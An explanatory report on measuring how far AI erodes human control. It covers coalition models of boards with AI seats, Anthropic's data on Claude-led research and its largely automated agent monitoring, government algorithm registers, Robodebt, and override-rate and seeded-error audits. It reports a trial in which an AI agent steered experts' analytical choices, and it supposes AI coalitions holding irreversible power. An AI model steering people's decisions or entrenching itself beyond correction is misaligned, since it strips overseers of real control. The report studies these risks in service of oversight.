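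A randomised trial suggests that influence over the early steps of a decision can be stronger than influence over the last one. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend what to do about a policy. They randomly assigned the agent to favour one of two defensible options on each of four analytical decisions, and again on the final recommendation. The specialists chose the option the agent favoured on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with 50% expected by chance.

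The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, its leans on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue the policy, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The specialists could still see every option and formally made every choice, but the agent had settled much of the outcome before they came to the recommendation.

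### The terminal state

The model also implies a terminal state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Every decisive group must then contain all of that coalition's members, so each of them has a veto, and the coalition never needs anyone else's agreement.

The board with three AI seats has reached this state in its own votes. But if the shareholders can dismiss the board, the AI is not decisive for all choices, because it does not control who sits on it. In the full terminal state, the coalition would also choose future decision-makers, so people outside it could not change the arrangement under the existing rules.

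Boudreaux gave RAND several reasons why such a state could be irreversible. AI systems would have to agree to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. Only the first reason follows from the coalitions themselves. The others are plausible, but analysts would need separate evidence for them.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish how much influence people have at a given time from how likely they are to lose it permanently. Coalition counts measure the first, so a country could score badly during a two-year experiment with automated agencies, even if it could easily end the experiment.

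The terminal state also need not involve AI. A board that acts only by unanimous vote has one minimal coalition, the whole board, which is decisive for every choice the board makes, yet all five humans have a veto. A human dictator is also a single minimal coalition. If the chief executive configures the AI that holds three seats, the board may have lost its influence to the chief executive. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* allows for power either to concentrate in small groups of people or to leave humans entirely. An inspector therefore has to check who is in the last remaining coalition and who controls any AI in it.

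The terminal state would come too late as a threshold for action, because it is by definition the point at which people can no longer reverse the change. Moon and Boudreaux propose monitoring how far away it is, but that distance has no obvious unit. The number of minimal coalitions on the board stays at 10 at first, then falls to 4 and then to 1 as the AI gains seats, but a board that requires unanimity starts at 1.

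*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) derives a critical threshold from a different kind of model, in which human capability and delegation to AI affect each other over time. Such a model could in principle indicate when a decline will become self-reinforcing, whereas the terminal state only describes where the decline would end.

Two earlier events would make better thresholds within a single institution. One is when the last all-human decisive coalition disappears, so people can no longer decide anything without AI. The other is when the first all-AI decisive coalition becomes possible, so AI can decide without people. On a five-seat board that needs three votes, both happen when AI gets its third seat. On a six-seat board that needs four votes, people lose the ability to decide alone when AI gets its third seat, and AI gains that ability with its fourth.

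Neither event necessarily means that the terminal state has arrived. If one AI model holds two seats on the five-seat board, an unrelated model holds one and humans hold two, the models can outvote the humans when they agree. But humans belong to three of the four minimal coalitions, so their votes still matter whenever the models disagree.

### Minimum human participation

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider setting minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes domains, such as democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure. The minimum in each domain would depend on what legitimacy and reversibility require there. They suggest that organisations such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could treat coalition composition as a measurable dimension of AI risk.

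Applying the minimum to coalitions is clearly better than applying it to seats. The board on which three AI members decide everything would satisfy a law that required at least 40% of members to be human, but not one that required a human in every decisive coalition.

Even that law gives people only the power to block decisions. On the six-seat board, where three members are human and one AI holds the other three seats, neither side can pass anything alone. If the board adopted a policy last year with the AI's support, the three humans cannot repeal it now without the AI's vote. Reversing a handover requires a stronger rule that lets humans decide without the AI's agreement, at least on questions about the AI's own role.

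The stronger rule does not have to put a person in charge of every small decision. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that agency does not require people to supervise every action or understand every component. A city could let software run its traffic lights without anyone approving each change, as long as the council could vote to replace the software and had another way to run the lights.

Staff shortages are a good reason to apply a minimum at this higher level. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) attributes that view to an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture. The Revolving Door Project says the Department of Transportation is considering whether some AI decisions need human oversight at all. If the law required a person to review each of a million routine cases, an understaffed department would probably either ignore the law or have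 people approve cases without reading them. Keeping a human majority on the few bodies that can change or withdraw the software would take far fewer people, though they would still need enough time and information to notice problems.

### Finding coalitions in real institutions

The groups that can decide are easy to count on a board with fixed seats and recorded votes. But most decisions in a ministry or a company involve no vote, and someone with no formal role may settle them. An inspector could start with statutes, company articles, lists of who may approve what, and software permissions. A payment system's settings, for example, determine whether an AI agent can release money without a second approval. These sources show who has formal authority to decide, and an inspector could check them every year at modest cost.

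Informal influence is harder to find because a decisive coalition is one that would prevail if others disagreed, and only disagreements provide direct evidence of that. Boudreaux suggested to RAND that observers track how often humans override AI, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks an AI system covers. These figures are much easier to collect than coalitions are to identify, but they are indirect evidence. If officials accept 98 of every 100 AI recommendations, they may have examined all 98 and agreed, or accepted them without examining any.

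Asking people how much an AI influenced their decisions may not help much. In the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues, more than half of the specialists rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. An inspector who interviewed them would have concluded that the AI played a small part.

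The trial's method is more promising. An auditor could take closed cases in which either of two outcomes was defensible, and give them to officials with an AI recommendation for one outcome, chosen at random. If the officials' decisions mostly followed the recommendation, the AI would have real influence over that kind of case, regardless of who had formal authority to decide. The test would be safe, because nobody's benefits or contract would depend on it, but it would be fairly expensive, and officials might behave differently if they knew that the cases were old.

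Such a test produces a rate, but coalition membership is yes or no. Specialists who follow an agent 86% of the time could still refuse, so the agent is not strictly decisive. An auditor could treat AI as decisive above some rate, such as 90%, but would have to justify that threshold. Boudreaux told RAND that the researchers were developing "agency audits" to assess what each new AI model might do to human decision-making. These audits would need a rule for whether to count an AI as decisive when people usually, but not always, follow it.

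### Tracking coalitions over time

Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations and governments to track the human composition of decisive coalitions over many years and across domains. This seems the most useful of their proposals for an international review. Reviewers could choose a fixed sample of bodies in each country, such as procurement panels, hospital boards and military targeting cells, and record every year whether humans could still decide without AI. Countries with different institutions could report this in the same form, although armed forces might refuse to.

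The reviewers would have to publish more than an average. Human influence on a single board can vanish in one step, but if thousands of boards lose it in different years, the national average will decline smoothly. The reviewers would also have to track which models the AI suppliers use. On the board where two unrelated AI models hold three seats between them, the humans' votes count because the models sometimes disagree. If the smaller supplier starts running its product on its rival's model, the three seats may become one bloc. The humans would then lose all their influence without any change in the board's rules or membership.

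The model can give an exact threshold for a single institution, such as the point at which humans can no longer overrule the AI, but not for a country or the world. If a reviewer found that 30% of sampled procurement panels had passed that point, whether this was an emergency would depend on which panels they were and whether a higher body could still restore human control.

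## The share of economic decisions made by AI

No statistical office publishes the share of economic decisions made by AI, either for all decisions or just for the major corporate ones that Kulveit and colleagues wanted to track. AI companies have the closest data because they can see what customers ask their models to do and what the models do inside the companies themselves. Anthropic has released both kinds of data for its model, Claude. As an AI developer, Anthropic is hardly typical of the economy, but its figures show how someone might construct this indicator and how much the result depends on definitions.

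### How Anthropic rated its own research

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of computing power.

Anthropic adapted its rating scale from the research group Epoch AI, which had divided an AI company's research into more than sixty tasks and rated from 0 to 5 how far it thought current AI automated each one. Claude "leads" a piece of work (level 4) if a person gives high-level instructions and supervises while Claude does most of the work, according to a Chinese news report by 杨, *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*. Claude at least collaborated with people (level 3 or above) on over 90% of the work and was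 fully autonomous (level 5) on none of it, according to a summary on a Korean developer forum, 박 (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*. AI's share of this research is therefore over 90%, 26% or zero, depending on whether counting starts at level 3, 4 or 5.

The choice of level also affects how fast the share seems to grow. Suppose researchers and Claude wrote most experiments together in February, and by August the researchers only described them and checked the results. Each task would have moved up by one level, but the share that Claude led would have jumped from almost nothing. A rise of 25 percentage points in six months doesn't mean that people's influence over the research fell by 25 points.

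Anthropic's own models rated the tasks. A model that grades work from its records might credit Claude with an idea that a researcher had worked out elsewhere and typed in as a brief instruction. If the grader rated similar work higher in August than in February, that would also have exaggerated the trend. According to 박, independent verification would need a common method across companies and a check of the grading model by an outside party or another company's model. Researchers could also rate a random sample of the tasks by hand.

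The figure is higher for programming. Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to a securities filing described in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). The headline of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) translates as "90% of Claude's code is now written by Claude", which is slightly different because the figure covers one month's contributions, not all the code already in use. Anthropic also reported the figure to investors ahead of a stock market listing, where a high number works in its favour.

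METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, spent part of October 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question. Still, an international review could not rely on evidence that its readers are not allowed to see.

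### The supervision that remained

In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working at once on its most widely used internal platform alone. 박 reports that an automated monitor covered all of the agents' actions and that people reviewed about 50 cases a week. The company analysed more than a billion agent decisions from that month, and the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, according to 杨, who points out that this is not an error rate.

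These figures imply that the monitor blocked over 21,000 decisions in the month, while people reviewed around 220 cases. Even if every reviewed case was a blocked decision, people looked at only about 1% of the blocks. Researchers also supervise their own agents by directing them and reading the results. But another AI system did nearly all of the checking of individual actions, and readers could easily get a different impression from the phrase "under human supervision".

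Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the user made most of the planning decisions (what to do) and Claude made most of the execution decisions (how to do it). Users who knew more about the subject got more work out of Claude per instruction. This looks more like an expert directing a capable assistant than someone losing control of the work, although the sessions came from the company's users and not specifically from its research staff.

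Choosing goals is also the part of AI research at which Claude is still weak, and people still do it, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The gap may be closing. An internal experiment tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in a project. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The experiment measured ability, and researchers can keep choosing the steps themselves, but they will have less reason to if Claude usually chooses at least as well.

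Human review of code has become a bottleneck at the company. According to the securities filing, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If engineers spent the same total time reading code as before, an amount of code that once got an hour of attention would now get 80 seconds. Engineers may catch mistakes in other ways, such as automated tests, but a person's approval of a change can't be as strong a sign of careful reading as it was in 2024.

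### Tasks that users delegate and tasks they share

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how customers use Claude, covers many more occupations. It separates automation, where a user hands over a task with little or no further input, from augmentation, where the user and Claude work on it together. In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) classed 52% of Claude.ai conversations from November 2025 as augmentation and 45% as automation. The March edition (Anthropic, 2026) used a week of data from February and found that augmentation had increased slightly, both on Claude.ai and among businesses that connect their own software to Claude.

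The best-known figures show no general move towards delegation over those three months, but this may be because delegated work was moving elsewhere. The June edition, Anthropic (2026), acknowledges that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, since more work now happens in long sessions with agents. It rates the AI's autonomy in each conversation from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, the company's agent for office work. About two-thirds of that difference came from people delegating more when doing the same kinds of task. For example, a blog post typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but a single human prompt in Claude Code.

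The difference shrank to 0.26 points when Anthropic compared only sessions that used its Sonnet models, so the product seems to matter as well as the model. This makes it hard to build a consistent series, because a million people could switch from chatting to using an agent and delegate much more as a result, while the split within chat conversations stayed at about half and half.

The classification also does not record who made the final decision. A request to edit an email, followed by a request to make it more casual, counts as automation even though the user judged each version. Anthropic has warned, according to HR Dive, that someone might ask Claude for a full memo, which would look like automation, and then rewrite it where the company cannot see. Users took 1.53 times as many turns in conversations about better-paid work as in those about the worst-paid work, which suggests that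 they stayed involved where the stakes for their employer were higher.

Another study of roughly 250,000 conversations on Claude.ai and Claude Code found that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of them, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026). This is evidence that people delegate important decisions to AI as well as trivial work. But every figure in this group is a share of conversations with Claude. A manager who fires someone without consulting any AI does not appear in the data, so none of these percentages measures AI's share of decisions.

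### What firms report

Surveys of firms could include decisions that don't involve AI, but the large official ones mostly measure AI use. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks firms whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, comes closer by asking about particular uses, but one of its categories combines software that automates workflows with software that assists in decision-making, and measuring AI's share of decisions requires separating the two.

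Anthropic also surveyed its users this spring and linked about 9,700 responses to records of how those people used Claude. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. The respondents were regular Claude users, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers. The question was also about what AI could do, and an employee may believe that AI could choose the company's suppliers while a purchasing manager continues to choose them.

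Recent coverage of gradual disempowerment has cited a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study of more than 20 companies. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) identifies it as an April 2026 report by MIT's Working Group on Generative AI and the Work of the Future. The working group looked at AI applications in four groups of industries and found that workers spent more time supervising automated systems and less time operating processes by hand. It also found no consistent pattern in how skill requirements changed.

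The study supports the claim that some jobs are shifting from doing work to overseeing it. It does not count decisions, and about 20 companies are too few to estimate a rate for an economy. It also does not show whether the new supervisors have more or less influence. A machine operator who becomes responsible for six automated lines may gain authority, or may just watch a screen and click "approve". EconoTimes also cites a position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, who argue that repeated requests to approve an agent's actions may make people pay less attention.

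A better survey would ask about specific decisions. For example, a statistical office could ask a sample of firms whether software ranked the bids for their last ten supplier contracts above a certain value, who chose the winners, and how often that person departed from the ranking. Firms already answer detailed questions about investment and wages, so they could answer these too, though they might be reluctant to report that nobody had read the bids.

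### Half of all share trading

Stock trading has been heavily automated for longer than almost any other economic activity. In a 2010 review of market structure, the US Securities and Exchange Commission noted that estimates typically put high-frequency trading at 50% or more of trading volume in US stocks. High-frequency traders use computers to place and cancel orders within fractions of a second. This is only part of algorithmic trading, which also includes software that a pension fund might use to sell a large holding gradually.

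On 6 May 2010, an automated selling program contributed to the "flash crash". A large investor used it to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts, which are agreements to buy or sell an asset later at a set price. The program was set to sell a fixed proportion of recent trading volume, regardless of price. Other automated traders rapidly passed the contracts among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. US share indices fell by several per cent within minutes and then mostly recovered.

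Regulators responded with circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices move too far. The US already had market-wide circuit breakers, introduced after the 1987 crash, and the SEC added pauses for individual shares. Under the current market-wide rules, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7%, except late in the trading day, and stops for the rest of the day if the index falls 20%. The SEC also required brokers to place risk controls on automated orders. None of these rules is based on the percentage of trades that algorithms make.

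Nobody treated that percentage as proof that humans had lost control, and with good reason. The investor had decided to sell, and the program only decided when and in what quantities. The owners of the shares could still change their instructions or switch the software off. The harm was easy to see in the prices, and the exchanges already had the authority to stop trading and cancelled many of the trades made at the most absurd prices.

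Trading is only a partly reassuring precedent, though. A halt gives people 15 minutes to think, after which the algorithms start again. People could not easily replace the algorithms, because no exchange could process today's volume with clerks and telephones. A circuit breaker also needs a sudden change to trigger it. If households' influence over the economy declined by 1% a year for 30 years, there would never be an equivalent of a 7% fall in one day.

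For an international declaration, a high AI share of economic decisions is weak evidence of disempowerment when people still choose the goals and can stop the process. For example, high-frequency traders accounted for half of trading volume in a market where investors mostly still decided what to own.

### A thousand small orders and one merger

AI's share of economic decisions can differ from its share of volume, and it depends on how decisions are counted. Suppose a company's AI places 1,000 orders of $1,000 each in a month, while its board decides on one $99 million merger. AI has made 99.9% of the decisions (1,000 of 1,001), but its orders account for 1% of the total value ($1 million of $100 million). Other reasonable counting rules give different shares.

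| Counting rule | AI | People | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each decision counts once | 1,000 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Each decision counts by its value | $1 million | $99 million | 1% |
| Only decisions above $10,000 count | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| The orders count as one AI decision | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| The orders count as one decision by the manager who set the ordering rules | 0 | 2 | 0% |

Counting decisions by number is easy to manipulate. If the AI split every order in half, its share would rise to 99.95% even though it bought the same goods. Agents make the problem worse because they can break one task into thousands of steps. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, so its staff's share by number would round to zero.

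Measuring AI's share of decisions by value, rather than by number, is a better way to detect the change that would worry people most. Suppose AI makes 99.9% of a company's decisions, but these account for only 1% of the total value because the board still decides on a merger. If the board handed that decision to AI, AI's share would rise from 99.9% to 100% by number and from 1% to 100% by value. But AI's share by value would also be 100% in a month with no merger, so the figure would need to be averaged over several years. Many important decisions also have no obvious price. Rejecting a job applicant costs the company almost nothing but may change the applicant's life.

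The table also does not capture agenda control, or influence over which options are considered, because every count would stay the same if AI had picked the merger candidates. Statisticians could reduce these problems by reporting separate shares for a few types of decision, such as hiring, lending, supplier contracts and acquisitions, and recording whether AI chose the options, recommended one or made the choice. Although harder to fit in a headline, those figures would be more useful than a single national percentage.

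### Adding labour share and AI's share of GDP

Labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. It relates to a different part of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, about whether the economy still needs people enough to pay them. Statisticians already calculate it for many countries, and the United Nations includes it in its Sustainable Development Goal indicators, so it is much easier to compare across countries than any count of decisions.

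Labour share can also reveal changes that AI's share of GDP would mostly miss, such as the law firm's switch from junior lawyers to a cheap subscription. Suppose an economy produces $100 million a year and pays $60 million of that in wages. Its firms then replace $20 million of wages with AI subscriptions costing $2 million, and total output stays the same. Leaving aside AI companies' own wages, labour share falls from 60% to 40%. AI's share of GDP, measured as the output of the AI industry, rises by only about 2 percentage points.

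A fall in labour share alone would not show that AI had caused it, because labour share can also fall when firms move factories abroad or when a few companies gain the power to raise prices. AI would be a more plausible cause if its share of GDP rose at the same time, and more plausible still if surveys showed that labour share fell most in the industries that delegate the most decisions to AI.

If AI took over most purchasing decisions while labour's share of income held steady, firms might be paying people to supervise the AI or moving them to work that AI does badly. Workers would keep their income and some bargaining power, but they might have little say in what their employers bought. This would be much closer to relative than to absolute disempowerment.

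### Against the four questions

Labour share is the only one of these measures that countries already publish regularly in a comparable form. Anthropic could update its 26% estimate every month, but for comparison other AI companies would have to use the same scale, and companies outside the industry would need a different list of tasks. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which reports the findings of a workshop on automated AI research, notes that evidence on the subject depends on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations about as much access as its internal risk assessment teams have, which would improve its own figures but would not provide figures for other companies.

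Most of the data measure the use of AI more closely than people's loss of influence. Anthropic's scale is more useful than a simple count because it separates work that people supervise from work they do not. The survey of supplier contracts would come closer to measuring influence, especially if it recorded how often managers rejected the software's ranking and what happened when they did.

No defensible threshold has emerged for the overall share. The share in trading passed 50% without any finding that people had lost control, and the merger example can produce almost any percentage. Even a company's own threshold for AI-driven research can be hard to apply. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But even after seeing a private version of the report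 and extensive internal data, METR could say only that it was plausible the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A rule about kinds of decision would be easier to defend than a percentage. For example, it could require an investigation when large firms begin to close factories or make acquisitions without a person who can refuse.

The share of research led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, so an annual survey could have missed nearly the whole rise. Figures from AI companies may give other industries an early warning if they adopt the same methods later. Labour's share of income is likely to respond much more slowly. In the simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues describe, wages rise before they collapse, so a government that waited for labour income to fall before acting could miss the years when workers still had the most bargaining power.

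## The share of government decisions made by AI

Governments publish more about their use of AI than most companies do. Several keep public registers of the systems their agencies use, and auditors in Sweden have counted how many official decisions computers made without human involvement. However, the registers can't be used to measure the share of decisions made by AI, because they list systems, and a single system may decide anywhere from zero to a million tax bills.

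### Three public registers

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, published its latest inventory of AI uses on 14 April 2026. It has 3,611 entries, and agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). That article counts 1,757 entries for 2024 and reports a rise of 105%. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the rise at 69%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,130.

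NASA accounted for more than a quarter of the smaller increase, with its entries rising from 18 to 425. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, the agency had started listing research projects and had not greatly changed its use of AI.

The inventory also may not show how widely an agency uses AI for everyday tasks. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists 20 common uses that an agency may report once, however many of its offices have them. They include sorting incoming emails, summarising long reports and writing first drafts of briefings. AI could control an agenda through these uses, because they affect what a decision-maker reads. An OMB official told a conference that more than three-quarters of the major agencies had each given a chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, but the inventory may list a chatbot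 with 10,000 users only once.

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template in which public bodies explain how and why they use a tool. The government introduced it in November 2021 and made it mandatory for central departments and many of their associated bodies in 2025. They had published 125 records by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*.

The Dutch register is larger because municipalities, provinces and water authorities can join it too. On 5 June 2026, Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 descriptions from 513 affiliated organisations, up from 1,034 descriptions the previous July. Amsterdam had published 69. Maastricht had joined but published none, more likely because it had not filled in the forms than because it used no algorithms. In December 2024, the transparency group Open State (2024) estimated that the register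 held only 2% of the government's impactful algorithms after two years. Most of its growth since then could come from officials registering algorithms they already used.

### Sweden counted decisions

Sweden's national audit office, Riksrevisionen, came much closer to measuring a share. In its *Automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen* (2020), 13 agencies reported making 148 million decisions about people and businesses in 2019. Computers made 121 million of these, or 82%, without any official taking part. Another 16 million went through automated processes but involved a caseworker.

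The agencies had automated 112 decision processes in total. An inventory like the American one would list these as 112 entries, about a quarter as many as NASA has, even though most of NASA's systems are still in research. A count of systems therefore cannot measure the share of decisions that are automated. However, as with company decisions, simply counting decisions gives a routine child benefit payment the same weight as a refusal of disability support.

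Computers made 82% of the decisions at these 13 agencies, but none of the 121 million decisions used AI. Swedish agencies have automated decisions since the 1970s with software that applies fixed rules.

Riksrevisionen, Sweden's national audit office, mostly approved of the automation. People got decisions faster, administrative costs did not rise, and the software treated similar cases more consistently. But the agencies reviewed too few high-risk cases by hand and rarely checked whether fully automated decisions had been correct. Riksrevisionen concluded that the agencies were poorly equipped to detect and fix mistakes.

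No later count covers the same agencies, and a new one would need an agreed definition. The Swedish government has told its social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, to report changes in its degree of automation. The agency replied in *En verksamhet och en ekonomi i balans* (2026) that it has no set definition of the term, but reported that computers were making more of the decisions on child benefit and parental benefit. It also took on about 750 more staff during 2025, mainly investigators and caseworkers, because many of its other benefits require a lot of investigation.

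Norway's welfare agency, Nav, lists the areas in which it decides some applications with no person involved, including child benefit, unemployment benefit and retirement pensions, but it doesn't give the number of decisions. AI may also influence decisions that caseworkers make. *Menneske og maskin* (Andresen and Nygaard, 2026) reports a test with Nav caseworkers of a prototype that supports assessments of what help a person needs. The caseworkers thought it could save time and reduce the risk of missing important information, but their trust depended on being able to see how it worked. If Nav adopted such a tool, the share of fully automated decisions would not change, because caseworkers would still make the decisions it supported. Sweden's auditors also left decision support out of their review.

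### Fixed rules, learned patterns and agents

Fixed-rule automation applies instructions that people wrote, such as paying a set amount for each child under 16. Machine learning derives patterns from past cases and might be used to score tax returns by how closely they resemble earlier frauds. An AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal. It might look up a claimant's records, request a missing payslip and draft the decision.

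These systems differ in how much influence they leave to people. With rule-based software, if parliament raises child benefit, a programmer changes one number and every later payment reflects the change. A legislature may have more control over that software than over a thousand caseworkers who each read the law slightly differently. But this requires staff who can turn law into code, a skill Riksrevisionen found critical. With machine learning, there may be no written rule to change. Brookings notes that an administrator can trace an odd result from a database query step by step, but may struggle to explain why an AI system suggested denying someone a benefit. An agent may also take different steps to reach a decision in each case.

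The registers often mix these types. The Dutch Algorithm Register classes a decision tree that helps the health inspectorate choose which new care providers to look at first as "impactful". It has 41 descriptions of high-risk AI systems, 653 of impactful algorithms and 757 of others. The Dutch tax authority reported 84 impactful algorithms and no high-risk AI in a letter to parliament on Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's publications site. The British template also covers AI and other complex algorithms, and *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* calls its definition deliberately broad.

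A broad definition suits a citizen who wants to know why a claim was rejected, but it is much less useful for tracking AI, because a newly registered 20-year-old benefits calculator adds as much to the total as a new AI agent.

### What governments promised

Some governments have set targets for automation. Abu Dhabi's digital strategy for 2025–2027 aims to automate 100% of government processes. Outsiders can check such a target only if the government says what counts as a process and whether a process still counts as automated when an official clicks "approve".

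In Sweden, expectations of automation may exceed what agencies can do. Försäkringskassan's *Svar på ISF-rapport* (2026) summarises a review by the social insurance inspectorate, which found that more steps could be automated, but that the wording of benefit rules, a shortage of reliable digital information and old IT systems made this hard to do on a large scale. Försäkringskassan had already automated the benefits with the largest volumes, where the savings were greatest. The remaining decisions are harder to automate, so Sweden's 82% may be a poor guide to how fast the rest will follow.

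Governments have done better at keeping promises of transparency. The UK government promised to publish a record for every relevant tool that its departments had identified by March 2025, and did so by the end of that year. The promise did not cover the departments' associated public bodies. After parliamentary concern about slow progress, described in another letter on Officiële bekendmakingen, Dutch ministries promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025. They set separate timetables for the much larger group of impactful algorithms.

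US agencies had until April 2026 to apply minimum risk management to "high-impact" AI or stop using it. Brookings found that more than 85% of the entries for deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about testing, monitoring, appeals or other safeguards. Agencies may have safeguards that they did not report, but an outside reviewer could not tell from the inventory.

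### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which looked for people who had been overpaid welfare, shows that an official's formal authority can mean little even when the software is very simple. Before the scheme, the welfare agency compared people's reported earnings with tax records, and staff investigated a mismatch before claiming a debt. From 2015, the agency automated most of that work, first in a pilot and then at full scale. It had made about 20,000 such interventions a year, but under the scheme it sent as many as 20,000 letters a week.

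The main error was dividing a person's annual income by 26 to estimate their income in each fortnight. The software did this because benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax office held annual figures. If someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits, the average was A$1,000 a fortnight. The person therefore appeared to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. People who received a letter had to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years before.

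Ministers and senior officials could have stopped the scheme, and government lawyers had warned in 2014, before it began, that debts based on averaging might not be lawful. In 2017, a tribunal member ruled in one person's case that they were not. The department accepted the ruling for that person's debt and did not appeal, but it continued to pursue everyone else's debts. It stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before the government conceded in court that such a debt was invalid. By then, the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 400,000 people over more than four years. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

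*Designing transparency for government AI* lists Robodebt among the controversies that public records of algorithms should help to prevent. With such a record, outside lawyers might well have learned of the averaging sooner. But people inside the government knew about the objection and carried on, so secrecy was only part of the problem.

Robodebt involved no AI and no permanent loss of control, since the government could stop it once it decided to. However, noticing errors did not reliably lead the government to act on them. A more capable system could make action even less likely, because its mistakes would be harder to explain than dividing annual income by 26.

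### The override rate

When an official still has to approve each decision, the simplest measure of control is the override rate, the share of AI recommendations that the official rejects or changes. An office's case system can often calculate this rate from existing records. In the interview with RAND, Boudreaux put more weight on the trend than on any single value.

A low rate may reflect either accurate software or rubber-stamping. Suppose three offices each handle 10,000 recommendations and override 100 of them.

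| Office | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones rejected | Correct ones rejected | Override rate | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 10 | 1% | 90% |
| B | 1,000 | 90 | 10 | 1% | 9% |
| C | 100 | 10 | 90 | 1% | 10% |

Three offices could override their software's recommendations equally often for different reasons. Office A has good software and alert officials. Office B's software is wrong ten times as often, and its officials miss most of the errors. Office C's officials mostly override recommendations that were right. Ordinary records would show only the override rate, because finding out how many recommendations were wrong requires reviewing the cases.

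A change in the override rate is also hard to interpret. A fall from 5% to 1% could result from a software upgrade or from a doubling of everyone's caseload. Recording how long officials spend on each case would help distinguish these causes. An official who approves 400 files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is enough to confirm a date of birth but not to assess a disability claim.

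Another proposal, from the Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me*, is that US law require an identifiable person to review life-altering AI decisions and document the reasons for approving or rejecting them. This would establish who was responsible, but it would be weaker evidence that the person thought independently. The specialists in the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues often justified their choices with the AI agent's own talking points. An official could also ask a chatbot to write the reasons.

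Fully automated decisions have no override rate, because no official is there to override them. To check Sweden's 121 million automated decisions, an auditor would have to re-examine a random sample by hand. Counting successful appeals is a poor substitute for such an audit, because many people who receive a wrong decision never appeal.

### Planting errors

A seeded-error test is the rubber-stamping test from *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* with a known number of planted mistakes.

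Suppose a tester hides 200 wrong recommendations among 10,000, and officials catch 30 of them. Their detection rate is 15%, whether they overrode 100 recommendations in total (an override rate of 1%) or 500 (5%).

The total number of overrides still matters for interpreting the 15%. Officials who rejected 1% of files at random would catch about two of the 200 planted errors, so those who caught 30 were clearly reading some of the files. Officials who rejected every file would catch all 200 without telling right recommendations from wrong ones. A tester should therefore report both how often officials reject correct recommendations and how often they catch wrong ones.

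The test can also give a rough estimate of how many real mistakes go uncorrected. Suppose the officials corrected 12 of the software's real mistakes during the same period. If real mistakes are as hard to spot as planted ones, those 12 are about 15% of the total, so the software made about 80 mistakes and about 68 went uncorrected.

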